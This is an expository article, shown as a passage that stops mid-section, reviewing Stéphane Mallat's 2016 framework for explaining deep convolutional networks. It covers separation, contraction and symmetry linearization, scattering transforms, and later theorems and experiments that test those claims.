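# Stéphane Mallat's "Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks" (2016) and how its claims have held up

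## The problem the paper poses and the answer it proposes

A deep convolutional network is a program that takes in an image, a sound or some other large array of numbers and outputs an answer about it, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. Each of its layers does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before, using weights learned from training examples. By 2015 such networks gave the best results in image classification and speech recognition, but mathematicians could not explain why they did so well on images they had not been trained on.

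Stéphane Mallat is a French mathematician who made his name with wavelets and has held the data science chair at the Collège de France since 2017, according to *Between mathematics and computer science* (2025) from the French research agency CNRS. Wavelets are short oscillating filters that respond to variation at one scale. Mallat set out a framework for explaining deep convolutional networks in *Understanding deep convolutional networks* (2016), a review article in a theme issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on adaptive data analysis.

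### Too many dimensions, too few examples

Mallat treats supervised learning as a problem of filling in the gaps in an unknown function f, which assigns the right answer f(x) to each input x. The learner sees q inputs with their answers and has to estimate f everywhere else. The task is called regression if the answer is a number, such as the energy of a molecule, and classification if it is a label. The running example here is handwritten digits, which the paper also uses at one point. In this example, x is the list of pixel brightnesses in a picture and f(x) is the digit somebody wrote.

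The obvious method is to copy the answer of the closest example, which works when f changes slowly and some example lies close by. With one variable, ten evenly spaced examples cover the range from 0 to 1 fairly well. With two variables, the same spacing takes a ten-by-ten grid, which Mallat drew in *Deep Neural Network Mathematical Mysteries for High Dimensional Learning*, his slides for a 2016 summer school. With d variables it takes 10^d points, an exponential growth known as the curse of dimensionality. Ten variables already need ten billion points, and Mallat wrote in *Sciences des données*, the summary of his 2018 lectures, that beyond about ten dimensions there are typically never enough examples for a precise answer. A greyscale photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million dimensions, so its grid would need 10^1,000,000 points. ImageNet, the collection on which convolutional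 networks had their breakthrough in 2012, supplied 1.2 million training images.

Ordinary smoothness does not remove the curse of dimensionality. If f changes at a bounded rate, the error with M samples falls only as M^(−1/d), so halving the error takes 2^d times as many samples. If f has s well-behaved derivatives, the rate improves to M^(−s/d), but this helps only when s is comparable to d, and there is no reason to expect an image classifier to have a million well-behaved derivatives. A classical theorem guarantees that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function, given enough units. In the slides, Mallat called this "No big deal" because the theorem does not remove the curse.

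So if learning from a modest number of examples works, f must have some much stronger regularity, and the learner must exploit it. Campagne (2020), in *Notes and Comments on S. Mallat's Lectures at Collège de France (2020)*, explains that the more a learner assumes beforehand, the smaller the set of candidate functions, and the fewer examples it takes to pick one. Mallat assumes from the start that the inputs fill a high-dimensional region, rather than making the familiar assumption that real data lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible images. The regularity that makes learning possible with fewer examples therefore has to come from f.

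### What a layer computes

Write x_0 for the input and x_j for the output of layer j. Every layer then has the form

x_j = ρ(W_j x_{j−1}),

where W_j is a linear operation whose weights come from training, and ρ is a fixed function that acts on each number separately.

W_j consists of filters, which are small grids of weights, typically fewer than ten positions across. In a convolution, the network slides a filter over the picture, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath at each position, and adds up the products. Each filter produces a map of responses, called a channel. One filter might respond to the vertical strokes of a digit and another to the horizontal ones. From the second layer on, a filter covers all the channels of the layer below and sums across them. The function ρ is usually the rectifier, max(0, α), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Most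 layers also subsample, which means they drop positions, for instance every second one in each direction. If the filters are Δ pixels wide and every layer halves the resolution, a number in layer j depends on a patch of the input about 2^j Δ pixels wide. With Δ = 5, the patch is about 10 pixels wide after the first layer and 160 after the fifth.

The network applies the same filters at every position, so shifting the digit shifts the maps and changes nothing else, apart from effects of the edges and the subsampling. Mallat interprets this as a built-in assumption about f, that a small shift of the picture should not change the answer.

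### Separation against contraction

The layers together replace x with a representation Φ(x), the list of numbers that comes out at the end. A good representation must not lose the answer. Two pictures of different digits have to keep different representations, and Mallat asks for a fixed distance between them:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≥ ε whenever f(x) ≠ f(x′).

This condition is called separation, and ε is the margin. In regression, the distance must be at least ε times the difference between the two answers. When separation holds, f(x) = f_0(Φ(x)) for some function f_0, so the learner can work with Φ(x) alone.

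But a representation that keeps everything is no easier to learn from than the original picture, so Φ should also be contractive, which means that it never increases the distance between two inputs and usually reduces it. The rectifier is a contraction. It maps 3 and −2, which are 5 apart, to 3 and 0, which are 3 apart. It maps both −1 and −4 to 0, and leaves 2 and 5 unchanged. Mallat requires the linear part to be contractive too, ‖W_j z‖ ≤ ‖z‖, but ordinary training does not enforce this. He notes that when the matrices have norms above 1, a tiny change to the input can grow into a large change in the output.

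Separation and contraction conflict. A map that sends every picture to zero contracts perfectly but separates nothing, while a map that leaves every picture unchanged keeps all the distances, including the useless ones. Distance between raw pixels is also a poor guide to which pictures belong together. If a thinly written 7 is shifted a few pixels to the right, its strokes no longer overlap the old ones, so the shifted copy may be as far from the original as a 1 is. Shrinking all distances equally would then bring the 7 and the 1 together as fast as the two 7s. The network has to shrink distances only along changes that leave the digit the same.

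If every layer is contractive, no later layer can restore a distance that an earlier one removed, so every layer has to preserve the margin. This is the sense in which Mallat calls deep networks "more conservative" than methods that try to solve the problem in one step. Contractive layers also can't create a margin, so images of different digits must already be at least ε apart in the original pixels. The theory therefore doesn't cover ambiguous images, such as a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7.

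### Flattening the harmless changes

The simplest way to remove variation is a linear projection, which drops some directions of the space. This preserves f only if f(x + z) = f(x) for every z in the dropped directions, which is rarely true for raw images. For example, averaging an image of a 7 with a copy shifted ten pixels to the right gives a faint double image, not a 7 shifted by five pixels. The shifted copies lie on a curve, while a linear projection can only remove variation along straight lines and flat subspaces.

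Linearization means changing the representation first, so that the curve becomes nearly straight. Write g.x for the picture that results from applying a transformation g to x, and |g| for the size of the transformation. Mallat asks for a constant C such that

‖Φ(g.x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C |g| ‖x‖.

A small transformation can then move the representation only a little. The condition also implies, at almost every point, that for small g the displacement is very close to a linear function of g, so the transformed copies of x stay near a flat space and a projection can discard the differences among them. Adding dimensions is no substitute for this. Mallat points out in the slides that in a space with more dimensions than there are training examples, a flat boundary can split the examples in almost any way. A split that is so easy to find need not carry over to new images.

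The transformations worth flattening are those that do not change the answer. A family of transformations G is a group of local symmetries of f if every input x has some range C_x > 0 such that f(g.x) = f(x) for all g in G with |g| < C_x. Translations of a digit are local symmetries, but they have only two parameters, horizontal and vertical, so removing them reduces the problem by two dimensions. Small deformations, which are smooth warpings that slant, stretch or bend the strokes, are a far larger family because every part of the picture may move differently.

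Deformations also show why the definition needs a range that depends on x. A 1 with its top bent slightly is still a 1, but if the top is bent further, it becomes a 7. The same strong bend might leave a 0 still recognizable as a 0. Mallat makes the general point that a deformation that preserves one digit can change another, and that nobody knows in advance how much deformation is safe. He therefore proposes to linearize small deformations first, then use training to choose which of the linearized directions a projection can drop.

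### Symmetries in place of neighbours

The curse of dimensionality prevents us from finding the harmless directions empirically by studying the examples around each training image. With so many variables, all the examples lie very far from one another (Zarka and Mallat, 2018, *L'apprentissage face à la malédiction de la grande dimension*), so there are no nearby examples to study.

The paper's central idea is to look for symmetries, which act on every image, instead of treating each image separately. If a slight slant leaves 7s as 7s, 3s as 3s and 4s as 4s, then every example in the training set is evidence about the same transformation, however far apart the examples are. Symmetries also combine, since performing one after another gives a third, so a few basic transformations can generate a whole group. In a 2016 talk, *Understanding (or not) Deep Convolutional Networks*, Mallat summarised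 the programme as "find the symmetries and linearise them."

This assumes that the functions people want to learn have many symmetries in common across their inputs. That is easy to believe for slanted digits but harder for chairs of different styles, which Mallat offers as an example of what deep layers must deal with. It is not obvious what transformation would turn one chair into another, or what it would do to a picture of a lamp. In his summer-school slides, Mallat listed the kind of groups involved as an open problem.

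### The chain of claims and what backs each one

Put in order, the argument has seven steps, and they do not all have the same standing.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. With only local smoothness, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d, so a learnable f must have stronger regularity. | Proved (classical approximation theory) |
| 2. If Φ separates f, then Φ(x) is enough to determine f(x). | Proved (follows from the definition) |
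| 3. A network with fixed wavelet filters, the scattering transform, linearizes small deformations. | Proved, in Mallat's earlier work |
| 4. If the symmetry groups grow with depth in a particular factorized way, every layer is a convolution along those symmetries. | Proved under that assumption |
| 5. Trained filters contract and linearize more complicated symmetries of f, layer by layer. | Proposed as an interpretation |
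| 6. Separate sets of channels ("fibers") preserve the margin by keeping apart patterns from different classes that contraction would otherwise merge. | Proposed as an interpretation |
| 7. The resulting representations are stable enough to explain why layers trained on one task are useful for another. | Proposed as an interpretation, with a "could" |

Everything here that concerns ordinary trained networks is interpretation. Step 4 comes closest to an exception because it is the only formally numbered result in the paper, but Mallat says that general deep networks need not satisfy its assumption, except for translations. In a related step, the preprint has an exact equation linking the symmetries of one layer to movements of the numbers within the next, which the journal version replaces with an approximation.

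The paper contains no numbered conjectures, so anyone who wants to test steps 5 to 7 must first extract a testable statement from the prose. The steps are also hard to test because the groups and fibers are, in Mallat's words, "mathematical ghosts behind filters, which are never computed". Training adjusts only the weights, so one cannot look up a network's symmetries directly. In his talk, Mallat conceded that the several roles of the linear operators are difficult to tell apart in a trained network.

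He did not present the result as a finished theory. The paper studies architectures and leaves aside how training finds the weights, and its conclusion calls the whole "only a framework". Mallat names three things that a full understanding would still need:

- **Complexity measures.** These would gauge how large a class of functions a network chooses from, and hence how much data the choice takes.
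- **Approximation theorems for high-dimensional functions.** These would identify the functions that deep networks approximate well. In the slides Mallat adds that the error should fall quickly as training examples accumulate.
- **Guaranteed convergence of filter optimization.** Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, on a landscape with many local minima. In practice it tends to reach a minimum that gives good accuracy on new examples, but the framework contains no proof that it must.

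## What has been proved

The theorems closest to Mallat's framework concern small deformations. A deformation moves each point u by a displacement g(u), which has a distance and a direction, and turns a picture x into g.x(u) = x(u − g(u)). Two numbers measure its size. ‖g‖∞ is the largest displacement anywhere, in pixels. ‖∇g‖∞ is the fastest rate at which the displacement changes from one point to the next, and the distance between neighbouring points grows or shrinks by at most this fraction. Moving a digit two pixels to the right gives ‖g‖∞ = 2 and ‖∇g‖∞ = 0. Stretching it by 1% gives ‖∇g‖∞ = 0.01.

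### Small deformations

The simplest representation that changes little under small deformations is a blurred image. If each pixel is replaced by the average over a window 2^J pixels wide, a shift much smaller than the window hardly changes the result. But blurring also removes detail finer than the window. If the window covers the whole image, only the mean brightness remains, so a 1 and a 7 written with the same amount of ink become identical.

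Fourier analysis writes a signal as a sum of waves. Shifting the signal moves the crests of each wave but doesn't change the wave's strength, so the list of strengths ignores shifts and still contains fine detail. But even a slight stretch can change the list greatly. Mallat (2011) showed in *Group Invariant Scattering* that stretching by a small fraction s moves a wave of frequency ξ by sξ, so the change grows with the frequency and no single constant can cap it. For example, if a wave's energy fills a band 5 wide around frequency 1,000, a 1% stretch moves the band by 10, and its Fourier strengths no longer overlap with those of the original.

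A wavelet transform uses filters that are copies of a single wavelet at different scales and, for images, different orientations. Their bands widen in proportion to the frequency. Sound calls for fairly narrow bands, about twelve to the octave, which makes them about 60 Hz wide at 1,000 Hz. A 1% stretch moves a wave at that frequency by 10 Hz, so most of the wave stays in the same band. At 10,000 Hz, the same stretch moves a wave by 100 Hz, but the band is 600 Hz wide. The shift is the same fraction of the bandwidth at every frequency, so one constant can serve for all of them.

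Wavelet responses still shift when the picture shifts, and they average to zero because they swing evenly between positive and negative. Mallat notes that any linear function of the responses that is unaffected by shifts must also be zero, so a nonlinear operation has to remove the sign before averaging (or the phase, if the wavelets are complex-valued). Taking the absolute value does this and leaves an envelope, which records where the picture varies at a given scale and how strongly. The average of the envelope is informative and stable. An operation of this type is preferable because any operation that commutes with every deformation and never expands distances must act on each position separately, as ρ does in a network layer.

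The averaged envelopes are the first-order scattering coefficients. Close relatives of them dominated image and speech recognition until about 2010, but only over small windows, such as patches of 16 by 16 pixels or 50 milliseconds of sound. Over larger windows, averaging loses too much of the variation within the envelope. The scattering transform recovers some of it by treating each envelope as a new signal and repeating the procedure, which gives second-order coefficients of the form

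| |x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂ | ⋆ φ,

where ⋆ stands for convolution, ψ₁ and ψ₂ are wavelets and φ is the averaging window. Suppose tones at 1,000 and 1,010 cycles per second sound together. Both fall into one band, and the first-order coefficient records only their joint strength. Their envelope beats ten times a second, and a second-order coefficient tuned to that slow frequency picks up the beat. In an image, second-order coefficients similarly relate fine strokes to their arrangement over a longer distance. Mallat stops at the second order because the energy beyond it is negligible in natural images and sounds.

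For coefficients up to order m, the deformation bound is

‖Φ(g.x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C m (2^(−J) ‖g‖∞ + ‖∇g‖∞) ‖x‖.

The left side is the distance between the representations of the deformed and the original picture. C is a constant that depends on neither the picture nor the deformation, and ‖x‖ measures the overall strength of the picture. With a window of 2^J = 16 pixels, a two-pixel shift makes the first term 2/16 = 0.125, and the second term is zero because every point moves equally. Stretching a picture 100 pixels wide by 1% from its left edge moves the right edge by one pixel, so the bracket is 1/16 + 0.01 = 0.0725. A wider window shrinks only the first term, so more averaging cannot remove the sensitivity to stretching, but that sensitivity stays proportional to the stretch, which is what linearization requires.

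This version simplifies the original theorem, whose bound has a further term for the second derivative of the displacement, which measures how abruptly the stretching changes. Mallat mentions this term in the 2016 paper but neglects it. The original also multiplies ‖∇g‖∞ by a logarithmic factor that can grow with J. In *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015), Wiatowski and Bölcskei pointed out that the bound then goes to infinity as the representation becomes fully invariant to shifts. Mallat had a corollary that avoids this for signals of limited extent, such as photographs. Wiatowski and Bölcskei also found that the proof needs a stricter limit on the deformation, which for images is ‖∇g‖∞ ≤ 1/4 instead of 1/2.

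A more basic limitation is that an upper bound on distances doesn't guarantee that different inputs stay apart. Mallat proved that, for suitable wavelets, the complete set of scattering coefficients preserves the input's total energy, but two very different images can have the same energy. The proof also relies on layers that never expand distances. Wavelet filters can be designed to meet this condition, but some trained networks violate it.

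### Symmetries that are not deformations

Many changes to an input that keep the correct answer the same do more than move points around. For example, raising a violin note by a semitone raises every frequency in it by about 6% without changing the note's length. Warping the time axis cannot do this, because squeezing time to raise the pitch would also shorten the note.

Mallat's solution uses two layers. The first converts a change in pitch into a shift across channels. If its filters are spaced at equal pitch intervals, twelve to the octave, raising a note by a semitone produces nearly the same responses one channel higher. The second layer can then slide its filters along pitch as well as time, just as an ordinary convolution slides them across an image. Rotation works similarly. If the first layer has filters at eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, rotating a digit by 45 degrees rotates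 each response map by 45 degrees and moves it two channels along.

Mallat describes this with terms from differential geometry. He calls a movement of numbers within a layer a parallel transport, g.x_j(v) = x_j(g.v), where v specifies both the position and the channel. A fiber is the set of all places that such movements connect. In the violin example, all combinations of time and pitch form a single fiber, and a change of pitch moves responses only within it.

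Fibers also help keep classes separate. A 1 with a bent top and a 7 may be barely more than the margin ε apart. If the filters put their responses to the two images on different fibers, the next layer can contract along each fiber without merging them. Mallat argues that this works best when most responses are zero, because contraction preserves the distance between a number and zero. He claims this for both the absolute value and the rectifier. It is true of the absolute value, but the rectifier preserves the distance only for positive numbers, since it maps both −3 and 0 to 0. The more a network contracts, the more pairs end up close to the margin, so it should need more fibers as it gets deeper. This plausibly explains why deep layers have so many specialized channels, but it hasn't been proved.

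The theorem in this part of the paper requires the symmetries to accumulate in an orderly way. If G_j is the group that acts on layer j, then

G_j = G_{j−1} ⋊ H_j,

which means that every layer keeps the symmetries of the layer below and adds a new group H_j. G_0 contains the translations. If H_1 contains the rotations, then G_1 contains all rigid movements, each of them a pair made up of a shift and a turn. The symbol ⋊ stands for a semidirect product, in which the order of the two parts can matter: shifting a picture to the right and then turning it by 90 degrees has a different result from turning it first. With time and pitch the order makes no difference, and G_1 is simply the group of shifts in a plane.

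Proposition 1 shows that under this condition each layer has the form

x_j(g, h, b) = ρ( Σ_v x_{j−1}(v) w_{j,h,b}(g⁻¹.v) ),

where g is an element of G_{j−1}, h is an element of H_j, b is the label of the fiber and the sum runs over all places v in the layer below. If g is a plain shift, this is an ordinary convolution. For other symmetries, the layer still uses the same weights w all along the fiber, and g carries them from place to place. The proof takes only a few lines. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, followed by ρ. If moving the inputs by g has to move the outputs by g, the weights at different places along the fiber can only be transported copies of one another.

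The proposition therefore derives the architecture from the symmetries. It does not show that a trained network has such symmetries beyond translations, and it gives no deformation bound. Mallat writes that the results for translations "can essentially be extended", and there are proofs for some known groups. His 2011 paper constructs a scattering transform that is invariant to translations and rotations together. Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, build multilayer representations that are invariant to any locally compact group, a broad class that includes rotations and shifts of pitch. They also show that invariance to rotation is compatible with stability to deformations. All these constructions start from a group that the designer already knows, and there is no such group for chairs of different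 styles.

### The missing pieces, ten years on

None of this supplies the complexity measures, approximation theorems and convergence guarantees that Mallat named as missing. According to Campagne's notes, Mallat still taught in his 2020 lectures that nobody really understands why networks do well on new examples. The publisher's summary of his September 2026 book, *Mathématiques de l'Intelligence pas si Artificielle* (CNRS Editions), stresses the continuity of ideas between wavelets and today's AI and mentions no such theorems. Other mathematicians have made progress on all three.

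Wiatowski and Bölcskei proved a bound on the effect of shifts for networks that replace wavelets with arbitrary filters, including learned ones, and use most common nonlinearities. They still require that no layer increase the distance between two inputs, which one can ensure by rescaling the filters. In their theorem, shifting the image by t pixels changes the features of layer n by at most a constant times t/(S_1 S_2 … S_n), where S_k is the subsampling factor of layer k. Five layers that each halve the resolution divide this bound by 32. Without subsampling, the features shift with the image, however deep the network is.

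Their deformation result is weaker than it looks. It applies to inputs that already change little under deformation, such as signals without very fine detail, and it holds because a network that never increases the distance between two inputs cannot enlarge that change. The same argument also applies to a network that outputs its input unchanged. Bietti and Mairal object that the result shows only that the representation is no more sensitive to deformation than the original signal.

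*The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* (2026) considers families of image filters whose bands, unlike those of wavelets, widen more slowly than the frequency increases. In one such family, the band at a frequency of about a million is about 1,000 wide, so stretching an image by 0.1% is enough to move a wave into the next band. For every such family that meets some mild conditions, there are inputs for which an arbitrarily small, smooth deformation changes the first layer's output by a fixed amount. These filters are stable only for sufficiently smooth inputs, and narrower bands require smoother inputs. This supports Mallat's choice of wavelets, but it also means that learned filters are not automatically stable.

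Bietti and Mairal proved a bound similar to Mallat's for networks that don't use wavelets. Their networks compare small patches of the image using kernels (similarity functions) and average the results in every layer. The bound on sensitivity to stretching grows in proportion to the number of layers and, for images, to roughly the cube of the patch width. One layer with patches nine pixels wide covers about as much of the image as two layers with patches three pixels wide, but its bound is about 13 times worse, because the greater width multiplies it by 27 and the smaller depth halves it. This favours many layers of small filters, which is how successful networks are built.

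The same construction gives each predictor f a single number, its norm ‖f‖, such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

A small norm guarantees stable predictions and limits how far accuracy can fall from training examples to new ones. The norm comes close to the complexity measure Mallat wanted, and one can bound it using the trained weights. But the guarantee for new examples covers only networks with certain smooth nonlinearities, not the usual rectifier. For rectifier networks, Bietti and Mairal prove only stability, and their bound includes the product of the norms of all the layers, which is 1,024 for ten layers of norm 2.

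In *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) count the ways a linear classifier can sort inputs into two classes using a network's outputs. If a network has 100 outputs and none is redundant, the classifier can achieve half of all possible sortings of 200 typical inputs. Averaging and subsampling generally lower this capacity, which quantifies the conflict between separation and contraction. A high capacity does not guarantee accuracy on new examples.

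Mallat's central premise is that symmetries reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, proved this for kernel methods. If N transformations form a group and leave the answer unchanged, building them into the learner cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of up to N, once the training set is large enough. A 28-by-28-pixel picture has 784 possible shifts if it wraps around at the edges, so the saving from shifts is at most 784-fold. On a grid with ten points per variable, each added variable multiplies the number of points by ten, so a 784-fold saving offsets fewer than three variables.

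Invariance to deformations could reduce the number of examples needed by far more, because there are so many deformations. If ten regions of a picture can each move in nine ways, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna extend their analysis to sets of transformations that do not form a group, such as shifts by at most a few pixels, but the answer is then only approximately invariant. Averaging over more transformations reduces the number of examples needed but can blur distinctions that matter.

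**Approximation.** Symmetry may not be the main reason deep networks escape the curse of dimensionality. *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) studies compositional functions, which nest simple functions inside one another. Suppose f combines its d variables in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, and each function that combines a pair has s well-behaved derivatives. To reach an error of ε, a deep network with the same structure needs on the order of (d − 1) ε^(−2/s) units, while the guarantee for a network with one hidden layer requires on the order of ε^(−d/s). With d = 8, s = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 70 units against 10,000. With 1,000 variables and the same s and ε, it is about 10,000 against 10^500.

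They conclude that the advantage comes mainly from each unit combining only a few inputs, rather than from using the same weights at every position. Mallat places much more importance on those shared weights, which express translation symmetry. The two explanations are compatible, since a function can be both compositional and symmetric. The theorem concerns the number of units, not the number of training examples, and it assumes that the network's structure matches that of f.

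**Convergence.** The best-known guarantees are for extremely wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that as the layers become infinitely wide, training changes each weight so little that the output depends almost linearly on the weights, which makes the optimization far easier to analyse. Du and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that training drives the training error to zero when the network is wide enough, including for some convolutional networks. The proof requires networks far wider than those used in practice. The result also holds for randomly assigned labels, so it cannot explain why networks do well on new pictures.

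These theorems also fit poorly with what Mallat set out to explain. Convergence is easiest to prove when the weights hardly move, but the filters then stay close to their random starting values and the network learns almost nothing about the symmetries of the task. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, found that convolutional networks become less accurate when they train in this way.

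## Networks built to follow the theory

Researchers can't look up the symmetries of a trained network, but they can build a network limited to the operations Mallat describes and measure how well it classifies. If it matches an ordinary network's accuracy, those operations are enough for the task. That makes Mallat's account more plausible but doesn't prove it, because the ordinary network may reach the same accuracy in some other way.

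Most of the tests use two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as birds and cars. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its top-1 error is the share of test pictures for which a network's top-ranked class is wrong. The networks are usually compared with a ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry numbers past some layers. ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, has a top-1 error of 30.2% on ImageNet. Much larger networks trained on far more pictures had brought this error below 10% well before 2026.

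### Digits, textures and reconstructions

The evidence in the 2016 paper comes mainly from the scattering transform, whose wavelet filters need no training. Mallat writes that a linear classifier applied to its output gives state-of-the-art results on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. He cites *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012), which he wrote with Joan Bruna. The lowest error in that paper, 0.43%, came from a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which can separate classes with curved boundaries, rather than from a linear classifier. A convolutional network trained on the same 60,000 digits had an error of 0.53%.

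Bruna and Mallat also tested linearization more directly with a simpler classifier. For each digit, it computes the average representation and the directions in which examples of that digit vary most. Together these define a flat space, and a new picture is assigned to the digit whose flat space is closest. If scattering turns deformations into nearly straight movements, deformed 7s should lie close to the flat space for 7s. As expected, with 40,000 training pictures and 140 directions per digit, the correct digit's flat space left out only about 2% of a picture's energy, while the closest flat space for a wrong digit left out about four times as much.

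This classifier outperformed the convolutional network when training examples were scarce. Its error was 4.7% against 7.18% with 300 training pictures, and 1.03% against 1.52% with 5,000. From 10,000 pictures on, the convolutional network was slightly ahead. This pattern would be expected if built-in knowledge about deformations takes the place of examples, because a network with enough examples can learn the same thing. With the same classifier and all 60,000 pictures, Fourier strengths computed over small windows gave an error of 1.80%, compared with 0.7% for scattering.

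Bruna and Mallat tested scattering on textures using photographs of 61 materials, taken in varying light and from varying angles. With 46 training pictures per material, scattering had an error of 0.2%, against 1.53% for an earlier method based on a dictionary of small texture elements. A plain Fourier spectrum with the same classifier had an error of 1%, so some of this gain did not come from scattering. Mallat's group later added wavelets that run along orientation, to handle textures seen at new angles and tilts in the test. *Scattering for Image Recognition*, a results page from the École normale supérieure in Paris, lists 93.07% accuracy for this version and 78.02% for the best competing method.

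Digits and textures are favourable cases for scattering because images of the same digit differ mainly by shifts and deformations, and a texture has the same statistics everywhere, so averaging over a wide window loses little. The results confirm that the proven properties of scattering are useful in practice, but do not test the more complicated symmetries Mallat attributes to trained networks.

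Mallat also examined how much of a picture the coefficients preserve. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the noise step by step until its scattering coefficients match the picture's. The averaging window covers the whole picture, so the coefficients contain no information about absolute position. A picture of N by N pixels, analysed with wavelets at K orientations, has about (K log₂ N)²/2 coefficients. For K = 8 and N = 256, this is about 2,048 coefficients for 65,536 pixels.

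Images reconstructed from these few numbers reproduce the geometry of textures, such as the filaments in a turbulent fluid, better than images from a Gaussian model that matches as many correlations as there are pixels. A picture with very few large wavelet responses can be reconstructed almost perfectly, apart from a shift. But a photograph of a motorcycle has less sparse responses, and its reconstruction looks very different and lacks the patterns needed to recognize the motorcycle.

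Mallat traces this to the contraction inequality |ρ(a) − ρ(b)| ≤ |a − b|, which becomes an equality for the absolute value when b is zero. For example, the sparse sets of responses (3, 0) and (0, −3) are about 4.2 apart, and so are their absolute values, (3, 0) and (0, 3). The denser sets (3, −3) and (−3, 3) are about 8.5 apart, but they have the same absolute values, (3, 3).

Reconstruction also depends on the number of coefficients. A narrower averaging window produces more of them, and reconstruction is good once there are about as many coefficients as pixels. But the representation then removes little of the variation that makes learning hard. Mallat concluded that wavelets can destroy structures they do not represent sparsely, and that a network needs filters adapted to its task.

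### A network with the predicted symmetries

In *Multiscale Hierarchical Convolutional Networks* (2017), Jacobsen, Oyallon and colleagues, including Mallat, built the kind of network that Mallat's proposition describes. In an ordinary network, the channels of a layer have no meaningful order. Theirs arranges its channels along several axes, called attributes, and slides its filters along these axes as well as across the picture. Each layer adds an attribute, and the deeper layers also sum over an old one to keep the arrays manageable. This leaves two spatial axes and three attributes with at most 16 values each. Training determines what the attributes represent.

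On CIFAR-10, the network classified 91.43% of the test pictures correctly with about 98,000 weights. All-CNN, a plain convolutional network of similar design, reached 92.75% with 1.3 million weights, and a ResNet with 20 layers reached 91.25% with 270,000. The count of 98,000 somewhat understates the number of weights used in training, when each filter is a sum of simpler pieces that have more weights in total. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network trailed All-CNN by a wider margin, with 62.01% against 66.29%.

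Jacobsen and colleagues tested whether the attributes correspond to anything recognizable, which good accuracy alone does not show. They took the network's response to a picture, shifted it along one attribute, and searched the training set for the picture whose response was closest to the result. Near the end of the network, shifting the response to a bird mostly led to other birds, though one shift led to a car. In early layers the matches belonged to different classes, and nobody could tell by looking at them which property the shift had changed. The evidence is a small set of example pictures, with no statistics.

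Even the matching birds are weak evidence, because the network's last step sums over the shifted attribute. By design, a shift along that attribute leaves the answer unchanged.

Jacobsen and colleagues point out the more basic difficulty that a shift along an attribute usually doesn't correspond to any transformation of the original picture. For example, if an attribute represents orientation, moving the responses along it without also rotating the response maps gives an array that no picture would produce. Mallat's local symmetries act on the input, whereas the learned shifts are symmetries only of the layers that follow. The experiment therefore shows that the architecture is workable, but not that it discovers the transformations connecting, say, chairs of different styles.

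### Contraction without loss of information

Rectifiers and subsampling lose information, so many researchers believed that networks succeed by discarding irrelevant detail layer by layer. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) tested this belief with a network that keeps all the information about a picture until its last step.

Each block of the network splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and rectifiers. To reverse the block, one computes F(b) again and subtracts it. For example, if a = 5, b = 2 and F(2) = 7, the outputs are 2 and 12, and 12 − 7 recovers a = 5. F can destroy information because reversing the block doesn't require inverting F. The network moves each 2 by 2 square of numbers into four channels, where an ordinary network would drop positions. It averages over positions only at the end,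 and then computes a score for each class.

One version of i-RevNet had a top-1 error of 24.7% on ImageNet, the same as a 50-layer ResNet, but it used 181 million weights, compared with the ResNet's 26 million. A version with 29 million weights, whose layers all have the same size as the input, had an error of 26.7%. Running this smaller version backwards restored test pictures with a relative error of about three millionths.

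So a network does not need to lose information gradually to classify well. This is compatible with contraction in Mallat's sense, because a map can shrink distances and still be reversible. For example, halving every number halves every distance, and doubling the results recovers the original numbers.

Jacobsen and colleagues found signs of this gentler kind of contraction in the smaller network by measuring how strongly its output reacts to small changes in a typical picture. Of about 150,000 independent directions of change, the 1,000 strongest accounted for 80% of the total squared reaction and the 10,000 strongest for 97%. The network is far less sensitive in most directions than in a few, but this does not show that it never increases the distance between two pictures, as Mallat's definition requires.

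The same network also provides evidence for linearization. On a subset of 100 classes, a linear classifier became more accurate at deeper layers, and so did one that copies the label of the nearest example. In the last layer, keeping only the roughly 200 directions of greatest variation hardly reduced accuracy. The network had arranged the classes so that a linear projection could discard the other directions, as Mallat proposed.

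### Separating and concentrating classes

Fixed wavelets can replace the early layers of an ordinary network. In *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), Oyallon and colleagues placed a trained ResNet on top of a scattering transform. The combined network left the right class out of its five best guesses for 11.4% of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 10.9% for ResNet-18. However, the ordinary layers on top could account for most of this accuracy in ways the theory does not describe.

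In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) used fixed wavelets for every spatial filter in the network. They trained only a final linear classifier and the weights that combine channels at a single position. They measured how well the classes were separated at each layer with the Fisher ratio, which compares the spread between class averages with the spread within each class. If two classes have averages of −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 3²/1² = 9. With a standard deviation of 2, it falls to 9/4 because the classes overlap more.

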